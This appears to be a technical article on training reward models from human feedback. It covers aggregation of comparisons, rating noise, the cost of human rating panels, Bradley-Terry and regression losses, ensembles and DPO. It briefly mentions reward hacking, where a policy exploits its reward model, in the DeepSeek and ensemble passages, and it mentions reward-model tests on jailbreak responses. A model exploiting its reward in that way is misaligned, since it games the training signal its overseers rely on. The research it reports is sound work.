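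The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give any response any score. The intuition is that the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, apart from a small technical correction. A response that wins more often overall must therefore get a higher score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins:

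| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score even though most people prefer A to B. The score depends on which alternatives the trainer happened to include, and including C helps B because everyone ranks C below B. Without C in the dataset, A would come first.

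Borda count also gives people a reason to misrepresent their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who want A falsely rank B last, B's average falls to 40% and A comes first with 60%.

The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The information is very valuable to the low-income minority. Fitting scores to everyone's comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out, although including it would benefit users more on average.

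Ratings can preserve this difference in strength. Suppose three of five raters give an answer without the grant a 4 and an answer with it a 3, while the other two give the first answer a 2 and the second a 5. The first answer wins three of the five comparisons, but the second has the higher average rating, 3.8 against 3.2.

Standardizing over these two answers alone would undo this advantage, because every rater's scores would become +1 and −1. The panel reward would then reflect only which answer most raters preferred, with +0.2 for the answer without the grant and −0.2 for the other.

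A reward model trained on comparisons has the same problem, since the theorem describes how such a model combines its labels. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that receives only comparisons can always recover the ordering by average benefit. The two orderings agree under some conditions, for example when individual opinions vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response.

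Averaging ratings isn't necessarily fairer than taking a vote. An average gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous, and raters can gain influence by exaggerating. Choosing between a vote and an average partly means deciding whether strong feelings should count for more.

### Keeping raters separate

Recording who gave each label lets the trainer examine disagreements before averaging the labels. Jha recommends keeping individual labels and reports that many public datasets make this difficult. One dataset he considered published only combined scores, and another had only one person judge each conversation.

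Other researchers train reward models to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets with several labels per comparison. If three of five people prefer a response, the model can learn from the 60% share instead of only from which response won.

The predicted spread can make training more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then had reward models score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model trained on all the data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of cases. One of their models that predicted a spread did so in 32.1% of cases when they used its average score, but in 13.4% when they used a very low point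 in its predicted range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed at 66.2%. The models scored prepared responses, so the test doesn't show how a policy trained on those scores would behave.

The main objection to keeping opinions separate is that a deployed model must give one response to each request. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) acknowledges that methods designed to respect diverse opinions can still end up with a single target. Mixed opinions can also make a reward model worse. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), combining pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. This is a reason to find out why people disagree, or to train on clearer labels.

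The objection is strongest for rules that must apply to everyone, such as whether to answer a dangerous request. It is weaker for length or tone, which a model can adapt to a user's instructions. Even when only one behavior is possible, separate records let the developer choose the rule for combining opinions. Suppose 60% of users rate response A 4.5 on average and the other 40% rate it 2, while both groups rate response B 3.2. A has the higher overall average, 3.5 against 3.2, but B is better for the less satisfied group. With only the combined scores, the developer could not see that a different rule might favor B.

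### What noisy rewards do to the update

Random rating errors average to zero, so they don't change the expected policy update, but they make individual updates less accurate. In the two-response example that introduced the baseline, accurate rewards of 4 and 3 moved the parameter θ by +0.25 at every draw. If the ratings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the moves have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 31% of updates go in the wrong direction. Averaging four samples per update reduces that share to 16%, and averaging 16 reduces it to about 2%.

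With real policies, updates already vary with the choice of responses, and rating noise adds to that variation. If true rewards have variance T around the baseline and rating errors have variance E, the total is T + E, compared with T for perfect ratings. An equally precise update then needs more samples by a factor of roughly (T + E)/T, which is 1 divided by the reliability of the reward. This estimate assumes that the errors are unrelated to the size of the gradient and that the average update is small compared with the variation.

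With the translation figures, one rater per response would require about 3.6 times as many samples as perfect ratings would. A panel of five would require 1.5 times as many, and a panel of 16 about 1.2 times. Larger panels need fewer samples but more human judgments for each one. A better baseline cannot remove the need for extra samples, because it subtracts the general level of the rewards and leaves the error in each rating.

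The number of samples needed can rise during training. As the policy's responses become more alike, the real differences in their quality shrink, while raters remain as inconsistent as before. If the standard deviation of true quality falls by half, T drops from 0.28 to 0.07 and E stays at 0.72. The reliability of a five-person average then falls from 0.66 to 0.33, and the update needs about three times as many samples as it would with perfect ratings. Standardizing within a small batch can make this worse, because it gives random differences between equally good responses the same spread as real ones.

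More samples don't correct errors that raters share. If a panel consistently overrates long answers, more samples make the policy move more steadily towards longer answers. Reusing a log of ratings creates a similar problem with random errors. If one careless rating makes a poor translation look excellent, every pass through the log rewards that translation again.

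## The time and cost of having people rate every training sample

Adding raters to a panel makes the reward more accurate, but each rater has to read every response the policy generates. In a normal-sized training run, that takes years of human work.

### A run with two million responses

Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps, and at each step the policy generates eight responses to each of 256 prompts. That makes 2,048 responses per step and 2,048,000 for the whole run. If five people rate each response and each rating takes one minute, the ratings take about 171,000 hours of work. At $20 an hour, they cost about $3.4 million.

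If the same five people rate every sample, each spends 34 hours on every step. The run takes nearly four years if they never stop, and more than 16 years if they work 40 hours a week. If 1,000 people share the work, each gives about ten ratings per step, which takes about ten minutes.

Suppose the developer instead trains a reward model on 50,000 comparisons collected in advance. If each comparison takes two minutes, because the rater has to read two responses, they take about 1,700 hours in total and cost $33,000. The reward model then scores all two million responses. The assumed number of comparisons is realistic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, although a language model did the judging.

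The panel costs about 100 times as much as the comparisons, partly because five people rate each response while only one person judges each pair. If five people judged every pair, the comparisons would cost $167,000, only a twentieth of the panel's cost.

Using one rater per response instead of a panel of five would also make direct rating cheaper. At the translation ratings' reliability of 0.28, the policy would have to generate about 2.4 times as many responses for an equally precise update. Each step would still need only about 4,800 ratings instead of 10,240, reducing the cost to $1.6 million.

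### The size of published runs

Training steps often use 2,048 responses. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) estimates the compute needed for JustRL, a recipe that uses 256 prompts with eight responses each, as in the example. NVIDIA also uses 2,048 responses, from 128 prompts with 16 responses each, in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). Some steps are smaller, such as those with 768 responses in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025).

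The number of steps varies more. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes a 100-step run for a small model, and *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a 500-step run for a model that learns to use tools. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps. The last two columns of the table show what a panel would have needed at five one-minute ratings per response and $20 an hour.

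| Run | Steps | Responses per step | Total responses | Rating hours | Rating cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Reward Engineering* | 100 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 8,500 | $171,000 |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 500 | 1,280 | 640,000 | 53,000 | $1.1 million |
| Example above | 1,000 | 2,048 | 2,048,000 | 171,000 | $3.4 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 512 | 5,324,800 | 444,000 | $8.9 million |

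Programs or language models supplied the rewards in the three published runs. One minute per rating would be far too little for R1-Zero, whose responses could reach 32,768 tokens early in training and 65,536 later. The later limit is roughly the length of a short novel.

Training on preferences can be much shorter than training on problems with checkable answers. In the final stage of training R1, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. If each of those steps had 512 responses and a panel rated them all, the ratings would take 17,000 hours and cost $341,000. But DeepSeek stopped at 400 steps because longer training risked teaching the policy to exploit the reward model, so that number doesn't show how many steps a panel would need.

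### Expert pay and longer work

Simple tasks typically pay $20 an hour. According to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, people who train AI systems earn $31 an hour on average, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. The figures come from Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data and says its own average pay is $111 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports that recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

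Pay also varies widely within one profession. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs lists a median advertised rate for legal work of $141 an hour on one platform and $20 on another. Some of the gap may reflect hiring in different countries, so a developer can't assume the cheaper platform offers the same expertise.

The cost can rise further when each judgment takes a long time. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets and slide decks. Experts in each occupation compared the results, taking over an hour per comparison on average. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewing a result took 109 minutes, more than a quarter of the 404 minutes an expert took to do the task.

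The next table applies several rates and reading times to the two-million-response run. A comparison takes twice as long as a rating. The last row is for an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Checking the record of its actions takes an hour.

| Material | Time per rating | Hourly pay | Five ratings of every response | 50,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
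| Short answers | 1 minute | $20 | $3.4 million | $33,000 |
| Short expert answers | 1 minute | $111 | $19 million | $185,000 |
| Long documents | 10 minutes | $111 | $189 million | $1.9 million |
| Agent records | 1 hour | $111 | $1.1 billion | $11 million |

Higher pay or longer reading time raises both costs by the same factor, so the panel remains about 100 times as expensive as the comparisons. But for agent records, even the comparisons cost $11 million, so a developer who wants expert judgments of such work will probably have to train the reward model on far fewer than 50,000 comparisons.

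In the well-funded GDPval experiment, three experts graded each of three results for 220 tasks, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per AI model. That would be slightly too few to rate every response once in a single step of the example run. Even at this scale, Patwardhan and colleagues list the cost of expert graders as a limitation of their test.

### Waiting for ratings

Hiring more raters doesn't change the wages paid for ratings, because the number of ratings stays the same. It does shorten the time training spends waiting for them, which saves money if the hardware would otherwise sit idle.

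The 100-step run in *Beyond Reward Engineering* took about 22 hours on 16 GPUs, or 13 minutes per step. If five people had each rated all 1,024 responses in every step, at one minute per response, each step would have taken another 17 hours. The run would have taken about ten weeks, even with the panel working around the clock.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a rental price of $2.49 an hour for this type of GPU. At that price, the original run costs about $880, and the hardware costs another $68,000 while it sits idle as the five raters work. With 500 raters, the wait falls to ten minutes per step and the idle hardware costs $680. The wages are $171,000 in both cases. A developer could also use the hardware for other work during the wait, but the run would take just as long.

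A large workforce can't remove the delay caused by the slowest ratings. Suppose that in the two-million-response run, one rating in 1,000 takes half an hour because someone is interrupted or gets a difficult response. A step with 10,240 ratings will contain about ten of these, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 28,000. So almost every step will take at least half an hour instead of ten minutes, although the average time per rating rises by only 3%. Over 1,000 steps, the total wait grows from seven days to three weeks.

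If a rater misses the deadline, the trainer could send the response to another rater or average four ratings instead of five. Neither remedy is ideal if difficult responses take longest to rate, because the deadline then excludes the most careful judgments of those responses.

Raters also have to wait for the computer. If 1,000 people rate for ten minutes and the next batch takes 13 minutes to arrive, they are idle more than half the time. Paying them for the whole period raises the wages in the example from $3.4 million to $7.8 million.

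To reduce waiting, the training system in *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps its GPUs generating responses while other processors compute slow rewards for completed ones. People could also rate responses in parallel, but the policy would keep changing while they worked, so their ratings would apply to an older version of it.

NVIDIA's olympiad recipe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* discards responses that are more than four updates old. With one update every 13 minutes, raters would have about 53 minutes to rate a response. Many expert judgments of the GDPval tasks would arrive too late. A longer limit would allow those judgments to be used, but the model would also train on more outdated responses.

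Overlapping doesn't reduce the number of people needed either. To keep up with 1,024 responses every 13 minutes, a developer needs almost 390 people rating at the same time, and enough others to replace them at the end of each shift.

Another option is to rate more responses at once and use them for several updates. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so R1-Zero's 10,400 updates needed only 650 rounds of generation. With a panel, training would stop 650 times instead of 10,400, but the raters would still judge all 5.3 million responses.

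Slow tasks can delay training even without human raters. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA moved software engineering into a separate stage because the model's attempts took so long to generate that they held up training on shorter tasks. Waiting for a panel to rate every sample could slow every task in the same way.

### Recruiting and checking raters

The calculations so far cover only the rating time, not the time spent recruiting and vetting raters. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues required candidates to have at least four years of experience in their occupation and to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

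When a live run needs many raters, even brief training is expensive. Giving 1,000 people three paid hours of training would cost $60,000, nearly twice the wages for all 50,000 comparisons. Ten people could make those comparisons in about a month, and training them would cost $600. A small team also makes it easier to notice when someone misunderstands the instructions.

Checking the quality of ratings also costs money. Adding ten test items with known answers to every 100 real items would add $341,000 to the cost of the panel and $3,300 to the cost of the reward model's comparisons. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software and has caught some of them using AI to critique the AI's output. If this goes unnoticed, the developer pays for human judgments that an AI made.

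More demanding work may need a second person to review it. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. Counting only the first worker's hourly pay therefore underestimates the cost of the finished data.

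A developer may also have trouble finding enough people. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. At the company's average rate, that buys about 36,000 hours, or a little over an hour per contractor. At that pace, the 171,000 hours in the example would occupy the entire workforce for nearly five days. Mercor's chief executive told Fast Company that AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as he can supply. He benefits from describing expert work as scarce, but a sudden request for 1,000 doctors would be hard to meet anyway.

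### The savings claimed in 2017

Christiano and colleagues estimated that using a reward model reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. In their Atari and robot experiments, a few hours of comparing short clips was enough for most tasks.

On Atari games, a training run lasted 50 million time steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second. People made 5,500 comparisons between pairs of 25-step clips, so they saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total. Compared with rating every step, this reduced the amount of play people watched by a factor of about 180 and the number of judgments they made by a factor of about 9,000. The claimed factor of 1,000 lies between these two figures.

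The policies trained this way were not always as good as those trained on the true score. In the simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. Training on human comparisons often worked only as well as training on 40% fewer error-free comparisons generated by a computer, and the system failed to learn the first level of Q*bert from human feedback.

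Christiano and colleagues also looked for the clip length that made the best use of people's time. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length, so the researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range. A longer clip gave more information per comparison but less per frame.

Their system avoided most of the waiting because the policy kept playing while contractors labelled clips and the reward model trained. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and could start several minutes early or late. If they worked faster than the system produced clips, they waited a minute and refreshed the page. The contractors' uneven pace could still harm the result by concentrating labels in a narrow part of training.

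"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) estimates that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were already similar, the paper concludes that further reductions in human feedback would bring diminishing returns.

Whether human feedback or computing costs more depends on the size of the training run. The 22-hour run on 16 GPUs costs about $880, far less than the $33,000 for 50,000 simple comparisons. The largest runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used up to 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $249,000 at $2.49 an hour. That rate is probably too low for the newer GPUs in those runs. For a run of that size, the comparisons cost less than the computing, but having a panel rate every response could still cost millions.

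### How developers buy labels

Developers often buy comparisons from data companies, which recruit and manage the raters. The developer and the data company first agree on detailed instructions, including how to handle unusual cases. Lambert reports that work in areas such as mathematics and programming has to be scheduled weeks ahead, and that data companies tend to favour large or well-known customers. These companies may also offer discounts on the first batches.

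He describes a typical small contract as lasting six weeks and costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries. The first deliveries help the buyer and vendor refine the instructions, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of them for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

This price is 15 times the wages for the 50,000 comparisons in the example. If a contract delivered that many, each would cost $10 instead of 67 cents, and discarding a third would raise the cost of each usable one to $15. Harder questions, expert raters and the vendor's own costs could explain part of the difference. Mercor's gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026, while its payments to contractors, at $4 million a day, come to about $1.5 billion a year. If the two figures describe roughly the same period, its customers pay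 about $1.37 for every dollar that reaches a contractor.

Weekly deliveries of labels suit a reward model, because the developer can collect the labels first and train later. They would be too slow for a panel that rates samples during training, since a run of 1,000 steps would take about 19 years at one delivery per step.

Some vendors can assemble workers much faster. In the Phoenix feature, a writer called Katya joined a Mercor project that stopped two days later, and the company cancelled it within days. Her next offer required her to attend an online introduction on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing the contract. Such arrangements let a developer start and stop labelling quickly, but they make workers' hours and income unpredictable and leave little time for the training that difficult ratings require.

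According to Lambert, some data vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. The default contract terms may also forbid the buyer from publishing the data or models made with it. A buyer whose training system isn't ready may have to keep paying for comparisons of responses from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never contributed to a finished model.

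Developers can save time and money by reusing existing labels. NVIDIA trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* partly on HelpSteer3, a published collection of human preferences, and on some of the 140,000 comparisons released by Arena, a website where users compare AI models. But existing labels may describe responses quite unlike those of the new policy. Lambert considers comparisons of responses from the model itself or closely related models particularly important for effective training.

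## How a reward model is trained on human labels

The comparisons give the developer a long list of winners and losers but no rewards. The usual method for turning comparisons into rewards comes from two OpenAI projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

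### Prompts, responses and comparisons

The prompts should resemble the requests that the finished model will receive. For InstructGPT, OpenAI mainly used prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions, with a limit of 200 per user. It put all of each user's prompts in either the training or the test data, so the tests measured how well the model handled requests from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts.

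One or more models then write several responses to each prompt. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, other models and the people who had written the posts. In an earlier project, labelers had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor, so Stiennon's team trained its labelers in detail and kept checking their choices. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

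InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Comparisons from the same prompt overlap so much that shuffling them all into one dataset made the reward model overfit within a single pass. OpenAI therefore put all the comparisons from a prompt into the same update and averaged their losses. This also saved computation, because the reward model evaluated each response only once. Nine responses need nine evaluations this way, compared with 72 if both responses in each of the 36 pairs are evaluated separately.

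The choice of which responses to pair affects how many labels are correct. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that raters make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. In their calculation, a tenfold increase in the variance of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 84.3%. They suggest comparing responses to different prompts, since these differ more in quality on average. The advantage depends on raters judging such pairs as reliably as responses to the same prompt. That is doubtful if, for example, one response is a poem and the other explains a tax rule.

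### A language model with a new last layer

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token in a text. Its last layer converts the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. To make a reward model, the trainer replaces this layer with one that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds the results to produce a single number.

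The new layer starts with random weights, while the rest of the network usually comes from the model after supervised fine-tuning. That network already distinguishes a polite answer from a rude one, so training mainly connects these distinctions to people's choices. The reward model can also be smaller than the policy. OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

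### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model links the scores of two responses, r_A and r_B, to the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The loss for a comparison is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's choice.

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.4. The difference of 0.6 corresponds to a 0.65 probability that the rater prefers A. The loss is 0.44 if the rater prefers A and 1.04 if the rater prefers B.

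Training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and an unexpected choice causes a larger change. If the trainer could adjust the two scores directly with a step size of 0.1, a vote for A would raise A's score by 0.035 and lower B's by the same amount. A's predicted chance of being chosen would rise from 64.6% to 66.2%. A vote for B would move each score by 0.065 in the opposite direction and lower A's chance to 61.6%.

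A real reward model scores all responses with the same weights, so a single comparison also changes the scores of similar texts. The method depends on this sharing because each response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison, far too few to give it a score of its own. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Arena's leaderboard, where 130 language models took part in more than 26,000 comparisons each on average, plenty to estimate one score per model. They proved that a suitable network can still recover the true differences in reward as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the text's features and that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly.

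Trainers usually go through the comparisons just once, according to Lambert, because further passes lead to overfitting.

### When raters split

Suppose five people compare A and B, and three prefer A. If p is the predicted probability that A wins, the total loss is −3 log p − 2 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.6. The fitted difference between the scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A four-to-one split gives about 1.39, so the difference is larger when the panel is less divided.

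If the trainer records only the majority's choice, the information about how the raters split is lost. When a pair has unanimous labels or only one label, its loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other's, so the limit on the gap comes from other pairs. For example, if raters prefer the more detailed answer in 60% of many similar pairs, a network that can't tell those pairs apart will learn a gap of about 0.41, even with one label per pair.

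Some trainers remove pairs on which raters disagree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people compare each pair on a scale that ran from one response being much better to the other being much better, with no option for a tie. They averaged the three most similar judgments, then dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement, measured by a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of this rise follows automatically from removing the pairs on which people disagreed. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the reward model has fewer examples of responses that are about equally good.

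### Setting the zero point and using the scores

Adding 10 to every score would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the trainer has to choose a zero point after fitting. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted them so that the labeler-written example responses averaged zero.

The trainer can then use the reward model to score every response during reinforcement learning, including responses to new prompts. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's policy on 31,000 prompts for which it had no human labels. One reward model can also score responses from several policies. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used one published reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, to train both a Gemma model and a Qwen model.

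OpenAI tested whether the scores reflected more than the tastes of particular labelers. It divided its labelers into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. Any two labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for a higher figure. The small drop is encouraging, but all the labelers had received the same instructions, and a very different group of people might be harder to predict.

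### What Bradley-Terry assumes about raters

Sun and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the formula. Each response has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal error to each value and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two errors follows the same logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, for every pair. The formula also follows if the errors come from changes in one person's judgment instead of differences between people, so we can't tell from a good fit why raters disagree.

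Under these assumptions, how often raters disagree about two responses depends only on the gap between their scores. If A beats B with odds of 1.5 to 1 and B beats C with the same odds, A must beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. Groups with opposing tastes can break this rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the scores then follow the Borda count.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports another exception in 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 non-tied votes, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Votes between two versions of one model were as one-sided as the formula would predict if the score gap were 37% larger. The gap would have to be 26% larger for different sizes of the same generation and 12% larger for other models from the same company. A likely reason is that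 similar answers differ in only a few details, so raters tend to agree on which is better, whereas choosing between very different answers is more a matter of taste.

The error hardly affected the leaderboard. After a correction for related models, no model moved more than three places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and widening the gap between two related models doesn't reverse their order.

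The problem may arise more often with a reward model, because many of its training pairs contain two responses from the same policy. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on the summarization data from Stiennon and colleagues. Pairs from the same policy behaved as if the gap were 17% larger than predicted, but the effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone. They consider the question unresolved.

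The effect of such an error would depend on how the scores are used. If the developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula, and that an ordinary classifier trained to predict whether each response won can also supply the scores. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the gap between two scores also matters. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's by about 148, compared with the reference model. If the true gap is 17% larger, the factor should be about 347. The policy would still shift toward the better response, but less than the raters' choices justify.

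### Training on ratings

A reward model can also learn to predict ratings. The trainer keeps the single-number output and minimizes the squared difference between the prediction and the rating. If several people rated the same response, the prediction with the smallest total squared error is the average of their ratings. The model therefore estimates the panel reward for responses that no panel has rated. Its scores also keep the absolute meaning of ratings, which comparisons lack.

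Wang and colleagues trained regression models on ratings and Bradley-Terry models on comparisons, using the same prompts and responses. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prepared pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. The best regression model scored 93.0. A plain Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5, and one that gave strong preferences up to three times the weight of slight ones scored 92.7. The 0.3-point gap between the regression model and the weighted Bradley-Terry model is too small on a test of this size to favour either method. A model trained first on ratings and then on weighted comparisons scored 93.7, so the two kinds of label did complement each other.

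Comparisons reveal differences too small to show up on a five-point scale. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Turning ratings into comparisons afterwards worked poorly in Wang and colleagues' early experiments because two responses both rated 3 produce no comparison, even if nearly everyone would choose the same one.

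Ratings can instead indicate how far apart two scores should be. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which used ratings from an AI model, subtracts a margin from the score difference before calculating the loss. The margin is larger when the ratings are further apart. In the example with scores of 1.0 and 0.4, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.44 to 0.91 when the rater prefers A, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta used a margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after its benefits shrank, according to Lambert. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, adding a margin to the plain Bradley-Terry model did not change its score of 91.5.

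Squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not match what raters mean. Kharyal and colleagues avoid this by taking one example from each rating level, ranking the examples by predicted reward and penalizing the squared difference between rank and rating. If three examples have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. White and colleagues treat the ratings as separate categories and found that the best number of categories depended on the task. Five or six worked well in one simulated robot task, but adding categories made the results worse in another. Neither method has the same track record with language models as Bradley-Terry, which Lambert describes as the basis of most preference training.

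The choice between regression and Bradley-Terry usually depends on the labels available. Regression suits a developer who has ratings of single responses or needs to know whether a response is good enough to use, while Bradley-Terry suits one who has comparisons or wants to distinguish between responses that are all fairly good.

### Ensembles of reward models

A single reward model's score doesn't show how reliable it is for an unfamiliar response. One remedy is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same task with different random starting weights or different samples of the data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a version that takes little compute, with ten output layers on one shared language model. The researchers froze the language model and trained only the output layers, which have 2,048 weights each. The layers still scored the same responses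 differently, because the data were limited and training involves chance.

Suppose three reward models, adjusted to a common zero point and scale, score response A at 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1, and response B at 2.4, 0.3 and 1.2. B has the higher average, 1.3 compared with 1.1. If the trainer uses the lowest score, A ranks higher, with 1.0 compared with 0.3. A trainer can also subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. Both rules lower the reward for responses that the ensemble scores inconsistently, and developers use them to counter over-optimization. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) lists a second use for the ensemble, choosing which comparisons to send to raters.

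The members of an ensemble can agree on a question that divides people. If the data contain thousands of comparisons in which people split 60 to 40, every member can learn the same score gap of 0.41. Members may also give very different scores to a response that everyone would prefer, if the data contain nothing like it. A wide spread is therefore a reason to collect more labels, but it isn't evidence that a question is controversial.

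A narrow spread is weaker evidence that a score is right, because members trained on the same labels can all learn to overrate long answers, just as every rater on a panel can. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's spread was only weakly related to its error, partly because all members started from the same language model. Ensembles whose members went through separate pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, performed better than those whose members differed only in the later stage. Their members still shared some failures, and separate pretraining takes far more compute than training ten small output layers.

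Another option is to train one reward model to output a range of likely rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for this approach, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of it.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the policy that maximizes the penalized reward, p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(r/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

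r(x, y) = β log [ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the *implicit reward*,

r̂(x, y) = β log [ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ],

which a computer can calculate from the policy and the reference model. If the rater preferred response w to response l, the loss is

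−log [ 1 / (1 + e^(−(r̂(x, w) − r̂(x, l)))) ].

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. Minimizing it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and the change is largest when the other response has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could ruin the model's output.

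Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l. The implicit rewards are then 0.07 and −0.07, the predicted chance that w wins is 53%, and the loss is 0.63. For the prediction to match a panel that splits three to two for w, the probability of w relative to l would have to rise by a factor of about 58. Reinforcement learning with a perfectly fitted reward model would have the same target.

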